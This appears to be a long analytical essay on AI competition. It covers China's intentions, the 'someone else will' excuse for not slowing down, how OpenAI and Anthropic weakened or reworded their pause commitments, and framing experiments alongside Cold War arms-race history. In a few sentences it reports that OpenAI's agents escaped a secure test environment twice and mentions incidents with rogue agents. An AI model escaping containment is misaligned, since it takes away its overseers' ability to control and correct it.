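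Xi has described China's aim as keeping others from dominating. In July 2026 he said that no single country should monopolize AI, according to Stanciuc's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026), which also describes a jab at American export controls. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) say his speech drew on an old Chinese story about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. If this is sincere, China's leaders may want to keep up with America without wanting to rule anyone. But from Washington, an effort to keep up can look much like an effort to win, as in any security dilemma.

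### Why intentions are hard to read

Official texts are an unreliable guide to what Chinese labs are doing. Qian reports that state-backed labs interpret the AI+ Initiative creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. Chinese scientists have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals when they seek public money, as American founders do to talk about AGI when they seek private money. Comparing only what they say would exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

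Capabilities are not much better as evidence of intent, because the same capability can serve different goals. A company can use a large data center to answer customers' questions or to train a frontier model. Coding agents are a profitable product, and they also speed up AI research. MiniMax could have automated most of its programming just to save money, without any interest in AGI.

Governments have misjudged rivals before. He and Heeks recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that turned out not to exist. The CSET report on Wuhan warns that the United States and its allies could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real push for AGI, because they have no reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI.

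China also doesn't have a single set of intentions. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic about whether policymakers, labs and investors, considered separately, are committed to AGI. Liang could be racing while the officials who regulate him are not. Americans are divided too, and Amodei and Krishnan have disagreed about whether AGI is close.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the two governments are not in the same race, but he warns that it could be destabilizing if some leaders see AI as a route to lasting dominance while others see it as an important but ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do. A government that saw AI as ordinary might not understand why a new data center alarmed its rival so much.

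### Evidence that could settle the question

The clearest sign that Beijing had started racing to AGI would be an order to concentrate computing power, such as telling Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei to give their chips to a single lab. A wish for better factories and hospitals would not explain such an order. This is why the feasibility studies in the five-year plan are worth watching. A cluster that thousands of companies could rent would fit the AI+ Initiative, but one with several times DeepSeek's computing power, reserved for a single lab's training runs, would be strong evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

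More secrecy would also be evidence of a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese labs still let anyone download many of their best models, which would be odd for a government to allow if it expected those models to bring it lasting dominance. There are small signs of greater caution. Reuters, for example, reported that China had warned its AI leaders against traveling to the United States. The case for a race would be stronger if labs stopped releasing their best models and their researchers stopped publishing, especially if the government had ordered it, since a company might also close its models just to make more money.

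Spending can reveal motives when nobody expects to earn the money back. *The three main doctrines* cites a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics. The sum shows that AI is a priority, but robots and business software can pay for themselves, so the motive could be commercial. That explanation would be poor if the state funded training runs far larger than customers would ever pay for. The test is less useful for American companies, which are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, because their investors may expect AGI itself to be enormously profitable.

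By these standards, OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to an all-out race for AGI than the Chinese government is. DeepSeek and Zhipu appear to want AGI too, but they have far fewer chips. Evidence that either government sought decisive strategic advantage would have to come from elsewhere, such as military plans to use AGI to disable the other's nuclear forces. Such plans would be among the best-kept secrets in either country, so the lack of public evidence for them is only a weak reason to think they don't exist.

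## Whether one firm can slow down alone

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the message, which became public through Altman and Musk's later court fight. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware, and OpenAI was founded about six months later.

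Altman was claiming that somebody would build powerful AI whatever he did, and that Google was the wrong company to build it first. AI firms often use the first claim alone as a reason not to slow down.

### If we don't, someone else will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover criticized this excuse in a 1975 paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Few people would accept this from a killer, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to answer. Glover judges actions this way, and as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, he accepts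 that an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he argues that such actions are rarer than they look.

The argument that someone else will release an unsafe model anyway depends on how certain that is. Suppose that releasing the model does 100 units of harm. If another company is certain to release an equally unsafe one on the same day, holding back prevents no harm. If the chance is 80%, holding back prevents 20 units on average, so a company that says "someone else probably will" still has a reason to hold back.

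A company may also argue that if it held back, another company would release a more harmful model. Suppose its own model would do 100 units of harm. If the chance of replacement is 80%, releasing first is less harmful only if the other company's model would do more than 125 units. At 50%, the other model would have to do more than 200. Altman thought the chance was close to 100%, so on his estimate releasing first would be less harmful even if Google's model were only slightly worse.

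But the chemical weapons laboratory has only one vacancy, so a scientist who takes it keeps somebody else out, whereas founding OpenAI gave Google another competitor. OpenAI could make the world safer only by beating Google or by influencing how Google behaved, and in 2022 and 2023 it influenced Google to move faster.

Glover calls this kind of effect a "spiral", in which each person's action makes others more likely to act the same way, as when people sell a currency because others are selling. Suppose that a launch provokes two rivals into releasing badly tested models, each of which does 15 units of extra harm. Those 30 units count against the launch even if somebody was bound to launch eventually. The excuse that someone else would have launched holds only if their launch would have set off the same rush at the same time.

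Restraint can also spread. Glover thinks a scientist who refuses the job on principle may slightly improve the moral climate among colleagues, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. He concedes that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers might still do more good by taking the job, but thinks a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A frontier firm is much more like Russell, because its rivals watch it closely.

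A firm might reply that it adds only a little to the pace of AI. Glover answers this kind of argument with a story about a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. On their next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' plates. No villager can notice what any single bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, the equivalent of stealing one lunch. By the same reasoning, a company that shortens the time available for safety research by a week has done some harm, even if nobody can detect the harm.

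His argument gives less support to the view that a firm should stop simply because everyone should. A state that disarmed on that principle while its enemies kept their weapons might be destroyed, and he thinks a principle that ignores how others will respond can produce much worse results. A firm considering a pause therefore has to ask what its rivals would do.

### Who pays for a delay

Executives tend to describe slowing down alone as impossible. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that it was impossible unless regulators stepped in. A company cannot slow down if that would put it out of business, or if its owners would replace anyone who tried. Otherwise it can slow down, but doing so is expensive, and particular people bear the expense.

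Most of the loss from slowing down falls on investors and on employees who own shares. Customers lose much less, since they can switch to a rival's model. The danger from hurrying falls largely on people who own no shares and were never consulted. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, each at a value of around a trillion dollars. A delay that cut either company's value by a tenth would then have cost its owners about $100 billion. That is a powerful motive to keep going, but the company would still have been worth about $900 billion and could still have chosen to slow down.

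The more serious argument is that the public would be harmed too. If the careful company falls behind, it loses the money and advanced models it needs for safety research, and careless companies decide how fast everyone moves. Anthropic gave this reason when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were.

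OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires strong safeguards before the company releases any model with a "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified strict enough safeguards. But under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements in one of these areas if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

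Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it requires OpenAI only to be more protective than the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to misuse a model and the rival's stopped 40%, stopping 41% would satisfy it. That leaves the condition about overall risk as nearly the only limit on how far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards. But if a rival's model already helps anyone who wants to build a weapon, a second unguarded model may seem to add very little risk. Glover's bandits reasoned the same way about stealing beans.

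Anthropic's change was larger. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. The October 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and neither promise depended on what competitors did.

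Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For some dangers the two lists hardly differ. For example, Anthropic expects, even acting alone, to prevent its models from giving significant help to amateurs who want to make known kinds of biological weapon. The lists diverge for the most capable AI, which could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and reports checked by an outside expert,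 but it does not guarantee how safe such a model would be.

The new policy does contain promises to delay, and they depend on competitors:

| Company and year | What rivals are doing | What the company promises or permits itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI | Stop competing and help it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May weaken its own safeguards, on conditions |
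| Anthropic, 2026 | None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All that have or will soon have one can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are as good |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At least one is close and careless | No promise to delay |

Most people in this debate worry about the situation in the last row. It can easily arise, because one careless competitor is enough to cause it. If Anthropic had four close rivals and each had an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 66%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one.

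The two companies' rules also differ when rivals' practices are unknown. OpenAI may relax its rules only after confirming that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Since frontier firms keep much of their work secret, Anthropic's wording leaves it free to proceed in many more cases.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Armstrong's model gives him some support, since a leader that returned to full precautions alone would lose to a less careful team. But when Anthropic described the danger of a careless rival overtaking it during a safety pause, it wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old promise and added an exception for that situation.

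A company has a reason to drop a promise it no longer expects to keep, because governments might otherwise rely on it. But there is evidence that the old promise had done some good. GovAI writes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Rivals and legislators copied the testing and reporting more readily than the pledge to stop, but even this is evidence against the idea that one company's restraint changes nothing.

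In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. So it had given up its obligation to pause, but it had never said it was unable to do so.

### What it cost to hold back

That same month Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organizations, and gave up the revenue from everyone else. This probably cost it less than most delays would, because a company that withholds its best model loses few customers if nobody else sells an equivalent. Five months later investors were reportedly ready to value Anthropic at around a trillion dollars. The restriction plainly did not ruin the company, though it might have been worth more after a general release.

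Anthropic showed restraint in selling Mythos by limiting its release, as it had by delaying its first chatbot in 2022. The limit did not require Anthropic to stop training new models or using Mythos in its own work. Rivals also learned that such a model was possible, so the limited release may have done little to slow the competition to build the next one.

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in went further, because it interrupted training. On August 10 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra, its latest model, but still intended to release it. Eight days later OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI used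 the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them as an intruder would. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, while smaller runs continued. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the break-in had caught the company unaware.

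OpenAI also began monitoring its riskiest work, and the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that work requires. If it covered half of the company's computing, total use would rise by 10%. The extra use continues after training resumes, and a rival without such monitoring would have more computing power left for its models.

Two weeks is about 5% of the nine months by which Chinese models may have lagged American ones. Anthropic was the more immediate threat, and it said in August that it did not need to slow down. Yet by September 2 it had paused some training too, after more incidents with rogue AI agents. Fortune described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model.

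So OpenAI's closest rival did not simply race ahead while OpenAI paused. But it wasn't necessarily following OpenAI's example, since both companies had reason to fear what their own agents might do next. A break-in can lead to lawsuits and investigations and worry investors, especially just before a company sells shares, so stopping for two weeks may well have been the profitable choice. It would take much more restraint to stop because of a danger that fell mainly on people outside the company and that no journalist had yet discovered.

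The first pause also turned out to be too short. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again in September, despite the improvements the company had made. The second pause was broader than the first. From September 25, OpenAI suspended all training and testing of its most powerful models, as well as their use of tools, and gave no restart date, according to the French site Le Recul's article *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026).

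Four days later it released a new model, which had a "critical" rating for cybersecurity. Halting training doesn't necessarily conflict with launching a product in the same week, because a company earns money from models it has already trained. A training pause costs it little until the next model is late, and then the cost grows as the pause continues. The public can therefore face new risks from a company that has truthfully announced a pause.

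### Leaving or staying

Glover's scientist is an individual deciding whether to take a job, and people who work at frontier firms face the same choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged others to resign too in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

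The usual reply is that people who stay keep their influence. If everyone who worries about safety resigns, the people who remain will decide what to test and when to release. This is the replacement argument again, and it is more convincing for some jobs than others. A company will quickly replace someone who makes its models more capable, but it may not try very hard to replace someone who objects to launches.

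Glover would ask what else the person could do. A researcher who leaves can work on safety elsewhere, advise a legislature, or criticize a former employer without seeming hypocritical. Coxon's departure drew far more public attention to AI risk than most employees could attract from inside. But the effect of leaving also depends on where people go. The group that left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's closest competitor and, if Reuters was right about the rumor in 2022, one of the reasons OpenAI rushed to launch ChatGPT.

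Some people leave only because they do not want to take part. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's view that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to help them. He admires people who live by it but thinks it can be the wrong choice, because others may suffer so that one person can have a clear conscience. By his standard, a safety researcher who could prevent a dangerous release should stay. One who stays mainly because a replacement would do the same work has a much weaker reason.

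Employees have the most power when they act together. In 2023 OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to leave, and the same threat could have delayed a model. A company can replace employees who leave one at a time over several years, but it would find Bengio's appeal hard to ignore if hundreds of them accepted it in the same month.

### Who can decide to stop

Firms have clearly acted alone only in deciding which customers get a model and whether to stop training for a few weeks after a serious failure. No frontier firm that could have continued has held back long enough for a rival to overtake it, so nobody knows whether such a firm would recover or whether its rivals would use the time as badly as Anthropic fears. A company with a long lead could find out at much less risk than one barely ahead.

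A few people hold this discretion. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, internal safety advisers make recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. The advisers can't block that decision, though the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission. Outsiders can't hold either company to a pause that it has only reserved the right to make, and rivals can't count on one. If a firm drops its promise to pause and keeps only the option, its rivals have less reason to slow down themselves.

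## Whether calling something a race changes what people do

A company deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do, and critics of race rhetoric think talk of a race makes companies expect their rivals to keep going. Psychologists and economists have tested a simpler version of this idea by giving the same game different names and comparing how people play it.

### One game, two names

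The best-known test is in *The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). Stanford undergraduates played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same rules and payments, but the researchers called it the "Community Game" for half of them and the "Wall Street Game" for the other half. Residential assistants who knew the students had already rated how likely each one was to cooperate.

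In the first round, roughly two-thirds of the players cooperated in the Community Game and roughly one-third in the Wall Street Game. The assistants' ratings did not predict who cooperated. The results were similar when Israeli pilots, rated by their instructors, played under equivalent Hebrew names. Cooperation fell in later rounds under both names, because players defected in response to defection, but it stayed higher in the Community Game. The raters expected the name to change the cooperation rate by only 15 to 20 percentage points, about half its real effect.

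The Stanford experiment had only 48 players, and later results are weaker. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists four two-player experiments that set a "Community" name against a financial one and for which it gives a figure:

| Players | Name compared with "Community" | Extra cooperation under "Community" |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (the Stanford experiment) | Wall Street | 34.6 points |
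| 448 | Wall Street | 18.5 points |
| 204 | Stock Exchange | 10.7 points |
| 52 | Banker | −8.9 points |

The average effect, weighted by the number of players, is about 15 points. This is still large for a name, but less than half the original effect.

None of the listed experiments that compared a named game with an unnamed one found a significant difference. A politician who stopped saying "race" would be like an experimenter who left the game unnamed, so these results give little reason to expect that dropping the word alone would change much.

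*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) suggests that people who aren't given a label supply their own. An official who never hears the word "race" may likewise still think of China as a rival. The study described a game in which four people each decide how much of 100 units to put into a shared pot. When the game had no name, 61% of people said it reminded them of teamwork, and they said they would put in 56 units on average, against 45 for the rest. Other people, who were given a name for the game, offered 57 units in the "Teamwork Game" and 41 in the "Paying Taxes Game". When players had a chance of being paid, the gap between the two named games shrank to about 9 units and narrowly missed statistical significance.

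A name can even have the opposite effect from the one intended. Eriksson and Strimling recount that a "community" label raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany, probably because the German word *Gemeinschaft* has worse associations there. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) studied games in which a leader moves first and others follow. They found that contributions were lowest when they called the game "Community" and the leader a "First Mover", mainly because the leaders gave less.

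None of these experiments used the word "race". It might make people less cooperative, as "Wall Street" did, but it can also suggest rules, a referee and sportsmanship.

A game's name appears to affect play mainly by changing what players expect of each other. In the experiment with 448 players, the name had no effect when the second player could see the first player's move before choosing. If the same is true of AI, race talk should matter most where rivals can't see each other's actions. For example, a company knows when a competitor has released a model, but often can't tell whether that competitor has paused training.

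The 2023 experiment suggests that a competitive name might raise enmity as well as suspicion, in the terms of Armstrong's model. The researchers had 188 people in Zurich play a game in groups of four, and varied the game's name. The name made no difference when people made only one decision, but over ten rounds the Community groups contributed more than the Wall Street groups. People's concern for others, measured beforehand, also predicted their contributions less well in the Wall Street groups.

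### Learning to expect selfishness

Economics students hear for months that people pursue their own interests. This is closer to hearing years of race talk than to hearing a game's name once before playing it. *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports an experiment in which students played a prisoner's dilemma for money. Economics majors defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%.

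The difference nearly disappeared when players had time to talk and could promise to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises. Economics majors then defected 29% of the time and others 26%. The majors could still cooperate, but they needed more reason to expect cooperation from the other player. This is encouraging for talks between AI companies, although two students who have just talked for half an hour have more reason to trust each other than two companies with a trillion dollars at stake.

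Researchers disagree about whether the courses caused the difference or selfish students chose economics. Frank and colleagues found that students in other subjects defected less as they approached graduation, while economics majors hardly changed. That is consistent with the courses having an effect, but they compared different students at different stages. An earlier study by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames had a worse version of this problem because it compared economics graduate students with high school students and undergraduates.

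Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier had better data for separating the two explanations. Students at the University of Zurich decide each semester whether to give money to two funds for other students, so the researchers could follow the same people over time. They concluded that economics training did not make students more selfish, and that those who gave less had differed from the start.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, questioned whether games show how people behave in real life. They left stamped envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, and students in economics classes returned 56% of them, compared with 31% in other classes. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to infer too much from what students do in a laboratory.

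Self-selection is a problem for claims about race rhetoric too. If the people at frontier firms who talk most about winning also hurry most, the talk may have made them hurry, or they may have been competitive people who sought out those jobs. Frey and Meier's results make the second explanation more plausible than critics of race rhetoric usually assume.

### Voters and the China argument

Governments decide what rules AI companies face, so it also matters whether race talk changes voters' minds. Researchers could test this directly by asking two random groups whether they support a safety rule and mentioning the race with China to only one of them. With 1,000 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points. No published experiment from 2023 to 2026 appears to have done this for AI regulation.

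The closest study, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, is part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. It gave some people a short news article. One version urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and did little to change their views. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%. A third used a similar warning from Stephen Hawking and also had little effect, so the Musk article's effect might be partly due to chance or to Musk himself. Everyone in the study, including the people who read no article, had first been told that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how race talk affects someone who has not already heard it.

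A 2025 pilot by Zhang and Zu, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, varied who owned a technology. Among 199 Americans, support for using an advanced technology averaged 3.5 if an American firm owned it and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. The sample is small, and the result concerns Chinese products more than rules for American companies. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) argues that the same nationalist feelings can make people reject foreign AI and support their own country's. If so, race rhetoric might increase voters' support for both banning DeepSeek and helping OpenAI.

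Ordinary polls suggest that people can care about the race and still want regulation. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance. People who knew more about AI were no more worried than others about China leading, which suggests that the worry comes from their view of China. Yet Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. That question included the strongest form of the race argument, which did not win a majority but may have persuaded some respondents. We can't tell how many, because nobody asked a comparable group without mentioning China.

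Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary policies, without mentioning a race. People were 12 points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was clear in the United States but too weak to be statistically significant in China. People in most of the other countries favored international rules over national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Living in one of the two leading AI powers may make people less willing to share control, but the countries differ in many other ways, so race talk is only one possible reason.

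If race talk has helped to defeat safety rules, it has probably done so by persuading officials and legislators. They have far more at stake than a student in a laboratory experiment and, in principle, far better information. Nuclear history is the best evidence of how people in that position behave.

### The race against a German bomb

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that American leaders have wrongly believed before that they were in an arms race. Two of their main examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

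The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovakia. But in 1942, as the American project was growing into a huge industrial effort, the German army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. Germany continued research on a small scale, so from then on the United States was racing a competitor that had largely dropped out.

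In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made toward an atomic bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project once he knew that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan the next month.

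So false belief kept the project hurrying from 1942 to 1944, but it can't explain why the work continued afterwards. The United States was still at war with Japan. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was already a concern, since Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The government would also have to justify to Congress the nearly $2 billion it had spent, and Rotblat wrote that many colleagues simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would work.

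This suggests that correcting a mistake about a rival may not be enough to stop a race. By the time the correction came, there were other reasons to continue the project. Similarly, if an American AI company learned that Beijing had no interest in AGI, it would still have customers, investors and American competitors.

### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

The Soviet Union deliberately encouraged the belief in a "bomber gap". By the usual account, ten new long-range bombers flew over an air show near Moscow in July 1955, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred within a few years, but they built only a fraction of that number. The U-2 spy plane first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and its photographs soon cast doubt on the predictions. By then, Congress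 had given the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

The false belief clearly mattered here, because the case for the extra money depended on it. But people with an interest in more bombers were also the most willing to believe it. The Air Force's estimates tended to be higher than the CIA's, and Senator Stuart Symington, who led the hearings on it, had been the first secretary of the Air Force. The rivalry itself was real, since the Soviets had nuclear weapons and were building aircraft to carry them.

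The missile gap also began with a real achievement. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the gap in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number in service was about four, and the United States had many more.

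Kennedy's government nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some White House advisers thought several hundred fewer would be enough, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly doubted that Congress would accept a smaller number. The Air Force had wanted many more. A false belief had shaped the campaign, and domestic politics then kept the program large after officials knew the truth.

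The Soviet response to the American missile expansion is the best historical evidence for the critics' claim that believing in a race can create one. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for American superiority. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It might have built many of them anyway, but the American expansion gave it an extra reason to.

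Eisenhower's conduct counts against the idea that labels decide policy. His critics constantly told him, as they told everyone else, that the country was losing. But he had seen the U-2 photographs, so he could check the rhetoric and it had less effect on him. He resisted pressure for a crash program. The public and most of Congress had only the rhetoric to go on, because he couldn't publish the photographs without revealing the secret flights.

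### Rivals who really were racing

The two gaps are famous because the warnings about them were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often warnings of a race are right. Someone who knew only these two cases might conclude that such warnings are usually false.

Underestimates have been serious too. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have their first atomic bomb in the middle of 1953. The Soviets, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested one the following month. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the missiles the Soviets went on to deploy, and found that most of the forecasts had been too low. Officials who had been embarrassed by a false alarm may have been too slow to believe later warnings.

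Biological weapons are an even harder case for the critics. The United States had not called this a race, and President Nixon publicly ended the American offensive program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own program until tens of thousands of people worked in it. But the Soviet program was also partly the result of a false belief, because some of those involved thought the Americans were cheating. They had no way to verify American restraint, so it did not reassure them.

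Those who think competition drives AI can argue from this history that leaders respond mainly to capabilities and money. In December 2022, Google could see a million people using a rival's chatbot and didn't need anyone to call it a race. Chinese officials could likewise see that they could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips. The argument is strong when leaders can see the threat, but weaker when they have to guess, as American senators did about Soviet missiles and OpenAI seems to have done about Anthropic's chatbot.

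### How much carries over to AI

The laboratory results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be at an AI company. The students knew almost nothing about each other, so the game's name was one of the few clues they had. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei once worked together, and their companies study each other's products, prices and job advertisements. The word "race" is unlikely to add much to what they already know about each other.

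Higher stakes might also weaken the effect, although they don't eliminate cooperation. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that game-show contestants cooperated 50% of the time, close to the 53% in an earlier study of a similar game. But the contestants were playing in front of a television audience and didn't have to answer to shareholders or voters.

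The experiments are more useful for understanding when words matter. Words should most affect rivals who are undecided and can't observe each other, a description that fits Washington and Beijing better than OpenAI and Google.

Nuclear history is closer to AI in its stakes and in the kind of people making the decisions. The main difference is that only governments bought nuclear missiles, so a government that stopped believing in a missile gap could have canceled its order. AI companies also sell to the public, so false beliefs about China are likely to affect export controls, military spending and safety rules more than how fast companies build.

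In the nuclear cases, the damaging claims were about how many bombers and missiles the Soviets would have, and how soon. Calling the situation a race made those claims more alarming, but an official who predicted 500 Soviet missiles without calling it a race would have done nearly as much harm. The same is probably true of AI. Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" would have been just as misleading without any talk of winning.

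Americans' beliefs about China's AI already resemble the missile gap. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), they were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, although American models led the main rankings. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found a milder form of this mistaken belief in 2019. It has influenced policy less than the missile gap did, because President Trump says that America is ahead.

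A mistaken belief about Chinese AI is also easier to correct. Anyone can test a released Chinese model within hours, while Eisenhower needed a spy plane to count Soviet bombers. But outsiders can't test unreleased models, so an official who hears that a Chinese lab is secretly close to AGI has about as much evidence to judge the claim by as a senator had about Soviet weapons in 1958.

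## Whether naming a collective-action trap helps or hinders coordination

People who call AI development a race usually want someone to speed up, while people who call it a collective-action trap usually want everyone to slow down together. In 2026, employees and executives of frontier firms publicly described such a trap and asked for help escaping it. Their statements may have made a joint slowdown easier to arrange, but they may also have given each company a respectable reason to wait for the others to slow down first.

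### What a shared diagnosis makes possible

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made the hopeful case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked with OpenAI. They identified five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
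- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cheating on others who cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Talk can most directly change trust. Suppose three chief executives would each slow down if the other two did, but none has said so. Each may assume the others are determined to win, and then all three will race. If they announce their willingness publicly, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that each knows it and knows that the others know it too.

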